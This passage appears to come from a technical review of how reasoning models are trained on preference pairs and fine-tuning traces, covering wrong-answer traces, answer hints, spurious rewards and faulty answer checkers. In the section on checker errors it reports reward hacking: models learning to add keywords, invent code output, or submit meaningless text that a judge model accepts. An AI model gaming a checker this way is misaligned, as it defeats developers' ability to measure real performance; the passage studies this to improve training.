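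The same team also built pairs without checking any answers, taking the chosen responses from a 7-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. DPO on these pairs improved Nemotron-8B about as much as DPO on correct and incorrect traces from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter model's traces alone made Nemotron-8B worse. DPO can use weak traces because it only needs the chosen trace to be better than the rejected one, whereas fine-tuning copies a weak trace's faults along with its merits.

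To find out what "better" might mean, they had GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rate traces from 1 to 5 on five qualities. One was step coherence, which is lower when a trace has unexplained leaps, invalid transformations or numbers with no source. They then trained only on the pairs whose two traces had the largest gap in ratings for a given quality. Training on the top 5,000 pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500, scoring within 0.65 points of the full set's 60% on the harder mathematics tests. Selecting by step coherence was generally best or close to it.

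That makes step coherence a plausible selection rule, but the evidence has gaps. The pairs compare responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 92.6% and 61.0% on MATH. Many of the pairs with the largest coherence gap therefore probably ranked a right answer above a wrong one, so selecting for coherence may partly have meant selecting for correctness. The paper reports no results for a random subset of 5,000 pairs for comparison. Also, 87% of the top 1,000 pairs by step coherence were in the top 1,000 by strategy coherence, which rates the overall plan, so the experiment can hardly separate the effects of these two qualities.

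### Fine-tuning on wrong answers alone

When a model trains on preference pairs, it is hard to tell which of the two responses it learned from. Fine-tuning on one kind of trace at a time makes this easier to tell. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions to each problem from Google's open model Gemma-2-27B-IT. They built one training set from solutions with correct answers and another from those with wrong answers, and compared both with human-written solutions. The table gives the accuracy of the smaller Gemma-2-2B after training on each.

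| Test | Human-written solutions | Model's wrong answers | Model's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | none available | 16% | 36% |

On the first three tests, training on solutions that all ended in a wrong answer improved the model more than training on correct human solutions. The wrong solutions also beat the model's own correct ones on GSM8K, but that comparison is uneven. The 27-billion-parameter model rarely failed a GSM8K problem, so the wrong set contained only 594 traces, all on problems hard enough that the model failed them at least once. The correct set was a random sample of the same size, so its problems were probably easier.

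Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that combines three or four given numbers into a target. Correct traces were worth more than twice as much as wrong ones there, and the Llama and Qwen models that Chandra and colleagues trained on it showed a similar gap. (All these figures are each model's best score at any point during training, which flatters every column.)

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the test in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 competition problems, giving 22,222 with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. The researchers fine-tuned four models on each set and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests.

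| Model in training | Before training | Wrong answers only | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 25.9% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 43.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 38.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 26.7% | 29.2% |

When runs with a second loss function are included, the models trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct answers. That figure includes accuracy the models already had before training. Training on wrong answers improved accuracy by 94.7% as much as training on correct answers did. The pattern held with Gemma as the teacher and on the 2026 AIME, which is too recent for the models to have seen.

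Other results support filtering by correctness more clearly. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained large Qwen2.5 models on traces from smaller ones, with one trace per problem, and averaged the scores over four mathematics tests and GPQA.

| Student and teacher | Before training | Wrong answers only | All traces | Correct answers only |
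|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B taught by 1.5B | 30.7% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 50.8% |
| 14B taught by 7B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| 32B taught by 14B | 38.9% | 55.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% |

Training on traces with wrong answers helped again, but training on traces with correct answers helped more in every row. The correct traces also beat the full set, even though filtering left fewer traces and presumably easier problems. The benefit of filtering fell from 5.2 points with the weakest teacher to 1.1 with the strongest. This may be because a stronger teacher makes fewer, and perhaps smaller, errors for the filter to remove. But the students differed too, so three rows are only weak evidence of a trend.

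Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, report the opposite result, that filtering by answer lowered accuracy. They wanted to shorten a reasoning model's traces without losing accuracy. Training on all 1,000 of their traces gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another high-school competition. Training on only the traces with correct answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. They argue that the reasoning process can matter more than the outcome.

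This comparison is weak evidence. Only 421 traces had correct answers, so filtering also cut the data by more than half, and there was no random set of 421 to compare with. Each test has 30 problems, so the differences are only two problems and six. The scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests one attempt at each. The paper's main results average 16 attempts, and there what appears to be the same full method scores 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT. The HMMT score therefore differed by about 20 points between two measurements, as much as the supposed effect of filtering. The untrained model scored 73.3% on AIME, so its score on that test fell after training on either set.

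### Why would wrong answers teach anything?

Chandra and colleagues suspected that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own. Gemma-2-2B had a starting loss of 0.86 on human solutions to MATH, compared with 0.57 on the larger Gemma's traces with correct answers and 0.58 on those with wrong answers. To test this idea, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy rose from 17% to 20%, and that of the 9-billion-parameter version rose from 30% to 37%, higher than with correct model-written traces. But the small model assigned the paraphrases only slightly higher probability than the originals, so clearer wording may also have contributed.

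Resemblance helps explain why a model's wrong traces can beat a person's correct ones. It can't explain the difference between correct and wrong traces on Countdown, because the same model wrote both. Another experiment shows its limits more directly. Chandra and colleagues had the larger Gemma write deliberately bad solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with its correct ones. MATH accuracy fell steadily as their share rose:

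| Share of deliberately bad traces | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The small model could predict the bad traces as easily as the good ones, with a starting loss of 0.59. But a model trained only on the bad traces did worse than the untrained model, which scored 12%, or 17% when given four worked examples. So a familiar style is not enough if the reasoning contains nothing worth learning.

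Ordinary traces with wrong answers usually contain some useful reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten such traces from each of two models and judged that 6 and 7, respectively, had only minor problems. They also read ten traces with correct answers from each model and judged 4 and 2 to be fundamentally flawed. These samples are tiny, but they are consistent with the accuracy results. Training on ordinary wrong-answer traces gave 19% accuracy, about the same as training on a mixture with 25% bad traces.

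One of the flawed traces shows how close flawed reasoning can be to sound reasoning. A student must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. The model split the problem into three cases of three choices each and reached the correct total of 9, but it described the cases wrongly and counted the same programmes more than once. A sound solution also has three cases of three choices each: both mathematics courses, only algebra, or only geometry. The trace resembles a garbled version of that solution, and a model trained on it might learn the right strategy or the wrong justification.

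Yu and colleagues give an example of a wrong answer reached by mostly sound reasoning. The problem is to multiply 8/4 by 12/8, then 16/12, and so on up to 2008/2004. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 502. One trace identifies the pattern, writes out the terms and cancels them properly, but starts its index at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2. A model trained to imitate this trace is mostly imitating a good method. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their wrong traces include many near misses of this kind, so their result shows that training can tolerate local mistakes, but not that it can tolerate reasoning that fails completely.

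The researchers believe that such training mainly teaches a way of working, such as breaking a problem into steps and carrying a derivation through to the end. The scores of Qwen3-4B-Base support this. Before training, it solved 62.8% of problems on average when given 16 attempts at each, and 19% when given one. Training raised these scores to about 70% and 43%, whether the answers it trained on were correct or wrong. Most of the improvement therefore came from more reliably solving problems that the model could already solve occasionally. A trace with a slip near the end may be nearly as useful for this as a correct one.

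Filtering also removes the hard problems, because most attempts at them fail. Fan and colleagues explain their result this way. The lengths of their traces had a standard deviation of about 36,300 tokens before filtering and 8,300 after, which suggests that the filter discarded most of the long, exploratory traces.

Two of the larger experiments suggest that hard problems matter less than this. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on 444 problems that it already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, sampling each one repeatedly to keep the amount of data similar. It improved about as much as it did with 3,000 random problems. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the filtered sets gave better results even though filtering had removed some problems. However, the student models in both studies had little or no prior training in long reasoning. Fan and colleagues trained a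 model that already reasoned at length, which may have less to learn from easy problems. Comparing equal numbers of correct and wrong traces for the same problems would separate the effects, but none of the larger studies fully does this.

The most practical result for developers may be that wrong traces help when correct ones are scarce. Trained on only 512 correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% on Yu and colleagues' tests. Adding five times as many wrong traces raised the average to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew, as one would expect if a wrong trace is a slightly worse substitute for a correct one.

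### A warning from spurious rewards

Most of the models in these experiments belong to the Qwen family, which improves under almost any training signal. Besides random rewards, *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues tested rewards for wrong answers. They collected training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded responses that gave that answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 24.1 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 with correct labels. Rewarding any response that put its answer in a box, right or wrong, added 13.8 points.

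Almost none of this carried over to other model families. Llama models and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly showed no improvement or got worse under spurious rewards. OLMo made significant gains only with correct labels.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, which it did in 65% of its answers although it couldn't run the code. Its answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. The rewards apparently brought out a useful habit from pretraining without supplying any information about mathematics. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, rewards based on correct labels clearly outperformed the others, which changed scores by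 between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

When a Qwen model improves after training on wrong answers, the cause may therefore lie more in Qwen than in the wrong answers. The parallel is loose, because reinforcement learning and fine-tuning are different procedures. Wrong traces also beat human solutions for Gemma and Llama, so the basic finding isn't peculiar to Qwen. The claim that correctness hardly matters is less secure. In Yu and colleagues' table, wrong answers gave the three Qwen models 94% to 102% of the gain from correct ones, but gave Llama only 79%. With their second loss function, the figure for Llama was about 95%, so even this difference isn't firm. Shao and colleagues recommend testing any such finding on several model families before relying on it.

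### Correct answers written from a hint

If a model fails a problem on every attempt, rejection sampling has no correct sample to keep. In that case, STaR shows the model the reference answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, STaR adds it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had solved the problem unaided. Later methods have used the same technique to fill gaps in their data.

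A hint that gives the answer makes the answer filter nearly useless, because unsound reasoning can then reach that answer almost every time. As the previous section showed, filtering multiplies the odds that a trace is sound by a/b, where a and b are the chances that sound and unsound reasoning reach the reference answer. If b rises to equal a, the ratio is 1, so filtering doesn't change the odds and removes only the occasional trace that mistypes the answer.

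In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning suffers when the model sees the answer before writing its reasoning. They had Qwen3-8B solve the same mathematics problems under two prompts. One gave only the problem, and the other added the reference answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only traces with correct answers, from the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced one. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each set with identical settings.

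The unaided and hinted traces had all passed the same answer check. The model trained on unaided traces scored 95.1% on MATH-500, almost exactly its score before training, while the model trained on hinted traces scored 78.9%. Each figure is the mean of three runs that differed by less than two points. Training on hinted traces also lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on GSM8K and by 27.2 points, from 71.7% to 44.4%, on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

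The hinted traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, but their length wasn't the cause. Lee and colleagues cut each unaided trace to the length of its hinted counterpart, keeping the final answer, and a model trained on the shortened traces scored 95.0%.

### Seeing the answer or arguing towards it

The hinted prompt contained both the answer and an instruction to reach it. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues kept the answer and changed only the instruction.

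| Prompt used to write the training traces | MATH-500 after training |
|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.1% |
| Answer shown, with a request for reasoning that reaches it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it from scratch and state it only at the end | 90.7% |
| Answer shown, with either of two more neutral instructions | 93.7% and 94.3% |

Merely seeing the answer cost about a point. The request to argue towards it did most of the harm.

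Hinted traces also tend to state the answer earlier. Lee and colleagues found that the answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 26.6% of traces without a hint, 47.4% with the original hinted prompt, and 36.0% with the instruction to derive the answer first. This measure is crude, since a model can solve an easy problem early and spend the rest of the trace checking, but it identifies the harmful traces well. Training on the 438 hinted traces that stated the answer early gave 64.2%, while training on the other 497 gave 86.2%. Unaided traces for the same two groups of problems gave 94.0% and 94.8%, so differences between the problems do not explain the gap.

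They then deleted only the line where the answer first appeared in each of the 438 early-answer traces. That line was typically about 300 characters long, or 1.4% of the trace. Accuracy after training rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. This is surprising because the rest of the reasoning was still written with the answer in view. Perhaps the line hurts accuracy so much because it teaches the model to commit to an answer before working it out. That answer is always right during training, but the model has no hint to copy on a new problem.

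The model trained on hinted traces behaved as if it had learned this habit. On MATH-500, with no answer shown, it stated its eventual answer early 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other model. It also wrote longer traces than the other model, although it had trained on shorter ones, and it gave no usable answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%. Even on problems where both models gave an answer, it was 9.5 points less accurate.

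### How far does the harm extend?

Across eight reasoning models from four families, each trained on its own traces, training on hinted rather than unaided traces lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 29.8 points. The loss tended to be larger the more the hint led a model to state the answer early (correlation 0.96). Since this tendency can be measured before training, a developer could check a small batch of traces first. With only eight models, though, the correlation is a rough guide, and the smallest loss is hard to interpret because training on unaided traces had already cut that model's accuracy from 77.8% to 65.8%.

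Hints would do less harm in ordinary use than in the main experiment, which gave them even for problems the model could solve. Lee and colleagues therefore also imitated STaR, giving hints only for problems the model had failed to solve unaided. For Qwen3-8B, about 46% of the resulting training set came from hints, and accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 95.2% when they left the failed problems out. For a weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the scores were 90.7% and 92.2%. That model had started at 79.6%, so a developer who looked only at the improvement would think the hints had worked.

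In STaR, hints raised accuracy on multiple-choice commonsense questions. They may have done no visible harm because these questions need little derivation. Lee and colleagues also found no clear harm when they gave their trained models multiple-choice tests. The unaided and hinted versions scored 54.8% and 54.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 37.6% and 40.2% on GPQA-Diamond. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance. But they had trained these models on mathematics, so the results show only that the bad habit didn't spread to multiple-choice questions, not that hinted traces are safe to train on when the training questions are themselves multiple choice.

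In programming, too, training on solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote after being given a reference solution worked less well than training on solutions it wrote unaided. The pass rate on MBPP+, a stricter version of MBPP, was 58.8% with the first set and 68.3% with the second. Every program in both sets had passed its tests.

All of these experiments used fine-tuning, so we can only infer how they apply to preference pairs. The likelihood term in Pang and colleagues' loss amounts to fine-tuning on the chosen response, so training on a response written from a hint would probably instill the same habit. The effect of plain DPO is harder to predict. Standard GRPO avoids the problem because the model writes all its samples without seeing the answer. If developers need a chosen response to a problem their model always fails, it is safer to drop the problem or use a trace from a stronger model that solved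 it unaided. If they must show the answer, the instruction should at least ask for a derivation first.

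## What happens when the answer check is wrong?

A sound trace ends up among the rejected responses if the answer checker marks its final answer wrong by mistake. A checker extracts the answer, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. Any of these steps can fail, and sometimes the reference answer is wrong.

### From a response to a verdict

Extraction usually depends on the model putting its answer in an agreed place, such as a box or a line that begins "Final answer:". A model that solves the problem but leaves out the box gets no credit. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from the Tülu 3 project that the extraction method alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

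The second step, normalisation, removes differences that should not matter, such as spaces, punctuation and typesetting commands. The checker can then compare the answers character by character, numerically within some tolerance, or with an algebra program that tests whether two expressions are equal. Some equivalent answers are harder to match than "0.5" and "1/2". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π and 90°, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which the checker can match only by converting units. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the answer 1/e² − 1/6, which a character match rejects when the reference is the equal expression (6 − e²)/(6e²).

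A looser comparison can accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers that are off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or more. An error of one is at most 0.01% of a reference that large, so the cause is probably a tolerance meant for rounding.

No comparison method helps if the reference is wrong or lists only one of several valid answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reviewed 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and had to correct 372 (62%).

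### Which way do checkers err?

When rule-based checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. Huang and colleagues ran three popular checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared the results with GPT-4o's verdicts, which agreed closely with human ones. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, one checker rejected more than half of the correct answers. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, probably because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match.

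Whether a checker accepts a correct answer can depend heavily on settings that a developer may never look at. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection was an error. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and two configurations of one library disagreed on 49.9% of them. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on answer forms it was supposed to handle. These rewrites are artificial, so the percentages don't measure how often a checker fails on answers that models write.

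Judges that are themselves language models cope better with unusual notation, but they more often accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi collect these rates from separate studies:

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model as judge, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |

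Program tests, in the third row, are an exception among rule-based checkers. They tend to accept wrong programs that pass the few cases tested.

### Mislabelled preference pairs

To see how a faulty answer check affects preference data, suppose a model writes 30 samples for a problem and 20 have correct answers.

| Checker | Accepted | Rejected | Correct share of the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 20 correct | 10 wrong | 0% |
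| Misses 10% of correct answers | 18 correct | 2 correct, 10 wrong | 17% |
| Misses half of correct answers | 10 correct | 10 correct, 10 wrong | 50% |
| Misses 10% and accepts 10% of wrong answers | 18 correct, 1 wrong | 2 correct, 9 wrong | 18% |

If the checker misses 10% of correct answers, both the chosen and the rejected answer are correct in a sixth of randomly formed pairs. These pairs carry no information about correctness, but they favour whatever notation the checker recognises. A pair is reversed, with a wrong answer chosen over a correct one, only when the checker accepts the wrong answer and rejects the correct one. In the last row, this happens in only about 1% of pairs.

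As the model improves, correct answers make up a larger share of the rejected responses. If 27 of the 30 samples are correct and the checker misses 10% of them, nearly half of the rejected responses have correct answers. When all 30 are correct, Pang and colleagues' procedure should drop the problem. But with a 10% miss rate, there is a 96% chance that the checker rejects at least one sample, and the problem then produces ten pairs that all reject a correct answer.

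In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what share of a real pool of rejected responses was correct. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve problems from a large mathematics dataset and collected 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models re-examined them and agreed that 38.5% were correct. People who checked 200 of these found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, not of all the model's responses, as the paper's abstract describes it. It is therefore compatible with the 14% miss rate that Huang and colleagues found, since a checker with that miss rate would produce about the same share if the model solved 82% of the problems.

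False negatives can also leave a problem with no accepted answer. Early in reinforcement learning on hard problems, the checker in the TinyV study rejected every response to about 50% of the problems. Only about 35% actually had no correct response, so about 15% of the problems gave GRPO no signal even though the model had solved them at least once.

The DPO experiments closest to this question swap the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs, using general preference data instead of mathematics. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) found that swapping 10% or 30% of pairs slowed training, while swapping 40% clearly damaged the result. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a model trained with DPO on a planning task won 83.0% of comparisons against a larger model when 10% of the labels were swapped, 81.5% at 20% and 79.6% at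 30%. The same model without DPO won 47.7%.

These results suggest that DPO could easily withstand the 1% of reversed pairs in the example above. But the swaps were random, whereas a checker's mistakes tend to depend on the form of the answer. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this difference on simulated data. When the swaps depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, they could move the learned preference away from the true one. The paper's correction reduced the error in direction only from 0.591 to 0.566.

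### How random errors weaken the signal

A checker has two error rates, the share of correct answers it rejects (ρ⁻) and the share of wrong answers it accepts (ρ⁺). Its errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct.

With a reward of 1 or 0, a correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁻ − ρ⁺

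A perfect checker has J = 1. A checker that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative J. From the rates in the first table, J is 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the language model on MATH-500.

When GRPO turns rewards into advantages, subtracting the group's mean doesn't affect the difference between correct and wrong answers, but dividing by the standard deviation does. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in a large group

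average advantage of correct answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J / σ

where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q is the share of responses that the checker accepts. With 20 correct answers out of 30, a perfect checker gives a gap of 2.12. Missing 10% of the correct answers reduces it to 1.84, and missing half reduces it to 1.06.

The formula has the same form as the earlier one for sound and unsound reasoning, with 1 − ρ⁻ and ρ⁺ in place of a and b. As long as J is positive, training favours correct answers. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors then change the rate of learning but not its final outcome, so training with a checker at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy as training with an error-free one. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs, with different amounts of random error in the checks. Accuracy rose when J was positive,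 stayed about level at zero and fell when J was negative.

The theory describes unlimited training, but real training runs are limited. At J = 0.3, their model scored 16.0 when the checker's errors were mostly rejections of correct answers and 14.6 when they were mostly acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker. J weights the two errors equally, so it can't explain the gap between the first two scores. The equations also predict that any false negatives slow late training by more than the factor of 1/J suggests. The remaining error then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, instead of 1/t² without false negatives. And if training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, as GRPO's usually does, Gupta and Joshi note that accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training may not make up the loss.

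### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A consistent error depends on a feature of the response or the question. When it depends on the response, the model can learn to produce or avoid the feature that triggers it, which changes the error rates during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the true answer. They built different errors into the checker and trained two small models with each version. Both models began with about 20% accuracy or a little less.

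| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers written in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing a first keyword | 64.3% | 54.3% |
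| Accepts any response containing a second keyword | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and consistent rejections mostly delayed learning. The exception was OLMo, which ended 13.5 points lower when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Consistently rejecting one format did little harm because the models stopped using it. In an extreme case, when the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

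Consistent acceptance was far more damaging. With the first keyword, accuracy rose and then stalled. The keyword usually accompanied an ordinary worked solution, so the model kept its arithmetic and added the word. Once nearly every response contained the keyword and earned the reward, the model had little left to learn from. The second keyword usually accompanied program code, which the model could not run. Training reinforced writing code and inventing its output, and accuracy collapsed.

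Measuring J at the start would not have predicted either outcome. If few responses contain the keyword, the checker wrongly accepts few answers and J is close to 1. As the model adopts the keyword, ρ⁺ rises towards 1 and J falls towards 0. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model produced the triggering behaviour before training and whether that behaviour tended to occur with correct answers. A Qwen model already tuned to follow instructions never produced the second keyword, so the flaw had no effect on it.

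A checker with fewer errors can do more harm. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, the checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The models apparently learned to overestimate or underestimate from the one-sided tolerance.

Real judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that short pieces of text with no mathematical content led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. Models can find such weaknesses on their own during training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to recognise correct answers, which improved its performance on a fixed test. When they used the judge in reinforcement learning, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses fell, because the model had learned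 to submit meaningless text that the judge accepted.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning. A trigger has less chance to spread with a fixed set of preference pairs, because the model's new habits don't enter the data until the next round of sampling. With repeated rounds, as in Pang and colleagues' procedure, a habit that the checker rewards could probably grow in much the same way, but more slowly.

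### Harmless or destructive?

Two papers from spring 2026 reach conclusions that seem opposite, mostly because they examine different kinds of error. In their titles, Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect checker "good enough", while Zhu and Kang call noisy data "destructive".

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write short programs. In their main experiment, they occasionally reversed the test results for every response in a group, which flips the sign of each advantage in that group. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the true one, so it keeps the correct sign when p is below one half. They redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed rewards would usually have correct ones the next time. Average performance stayed within one point of the clean run up to p = 20% and within about two points at 30%, but dropped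 substantially at 40%. However, the confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of up to 2.9 points, and the researchers say that their results establish no general tolerance threshold.

Reversing the verdicts on individual responses did more damage than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors. This is probably because individual errors create differences in reward between responses that should be scored the same. If all eight responses in a group are correct, GRPO should learn nothing from them, and it still learns nothing if the checker reverses all eight verdicts. But if each verdict has a separate 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 57% chance that GRPO penalises at least one correct response.

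Zhu and Kang studied wrong reference answers, which stay wrong every time the problem appears. They started with the supposedly wrong labels from *Spurious Rewards*, which had helped a Qwen model almost as much as correct ones. Of 20 that they checked by hand, 8 were actually correct, and a fuller check led them to remove 16.4% of the dataset. Trained on the remaining wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean data, about the same score as with a reward that required only a boxed answer. It still beat the untrained model with one attempt per problem, so the harm was mostly the lost benefit of correct labels, but it did worse than the untrained model with several attempts.

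J helps explain why wrong references do more harm than random errors of the same frequency. On a problem with a wrong reference, the checker rejects every correct answer, so ρ⁻ is 1 and J equals −ρ⁺, which is never positive. A dataset with 10% wrong references may have a high average J, but on a tenth of its problems the model learns nothing or learns the wrong answer. The harm is greatest when the reference is a mistake the model already tends to make, because the checker will often reward it. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong references and 9.8 points with 100%. Replacing the references with random numbers was even worse and left the model below its starting accuracy. J alone doesn't predict this result, since a random number matches almost no answers and J should be close to zero.

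The same distinction applies when developers use a model's most common answer as the reference, as Moshkov and colleagues often did. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where only 37% of such references were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Most of the model's answers were wrong and didn't match the wrong reference, so the checker correctly rejected them. This high reward accuracy does little to help preference data, because every chosen response on a problem with a wrong reference has a wrong answer.

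A consistent false positive can also be fairly harmless if the model can't turn it into a general strategy. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a larger set of about a hundred. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new tasks differed by only 0.20 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 400 training steps. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task usually won't pass those for another, so the model had no single trick to learn. (Only about half of the wrongly accepted programs proved to be really wrong. In the other cases, the larger test set was at fault.)

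Models differ in how well they tolerate wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Of the 46 model-training studies they reviewed, 44 used Qwen, so claims that noise is harmless may rest largely on results from that one model family.

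### Repairing the checker

Rules seldom accept a wrong answer, so the obvious fix is to recheck only the answers they reject. In the TinyV study, a small language model rechecked each rejected answer, which added about 6% to the training cost. Average accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another.

Much of that gain came from a test that Xu and colleagues built from answers that are hard to check. On the other three tests, the first model's average rose by only 0.2 points and the second's by 1.6. The original checker was also known to fail on the training problems. But it graded the other three tests, so it may have missed some of the improvement there. Huang and colleagues tried a similar arrangement on a widely used dataset and gained 2.3 points over six tests, but training took 25.7% longer.

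A second check matters more when answers are complicated. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong judge made the most difference on problems whose answers are hard to verify, and less on competition problems with numerical answers. The open model GPT-OSS-120b gave the correct verdict on 95.2% of 168 such test cases.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to its behavior in training, as the fine-tuned judge showed. Huang and colleagues had better results with a judge that outputs only a verdict, with no written reasoning. Meaningless or manipulative text rarely fooled it, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training. The researchers suggest that judges that write out their reasoning are easier to fool because such text can steer that reasoning.

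Developers who build preference pairs can also discard any response on which the second judge and the rules disagree. They don't have to decide which is right, because ten pairs don't need all 30 samples. Suppose the rules miss half of the correct answers, leaving 10 correct and 10 wrong ones in the rejected pool. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter judge recognised 59% of wrongly rejected answers. At that rate, discarding the ones it recognised would leave about 4 correct answers among 14, and any mistakes by the judge would remove only a few usable wrong answers.

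Other methods leave the labels alone and correct the loss. For DPO, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a version that assumes a known share ε of pairs is reversed:

L = [ (1 − ε) × loss for the pair as labelled − ε × loss for the pair reversed ] / (1 − 2ε)

When a checker's two error rates are both ε, the denominator equals J. But the correction doesn't suit a rule-based checker well, because most of the checker's bad pairs contain two correct answers, and reversing such a pair doesn't fix it. Another approach estimates which pairs are reversed. With 20% of labels swapped, *PLC-DPO* (2026) gave the swapped pairs an average reversal probability of 0.47 and the others 0.20, so it separated the two groups only roughly.

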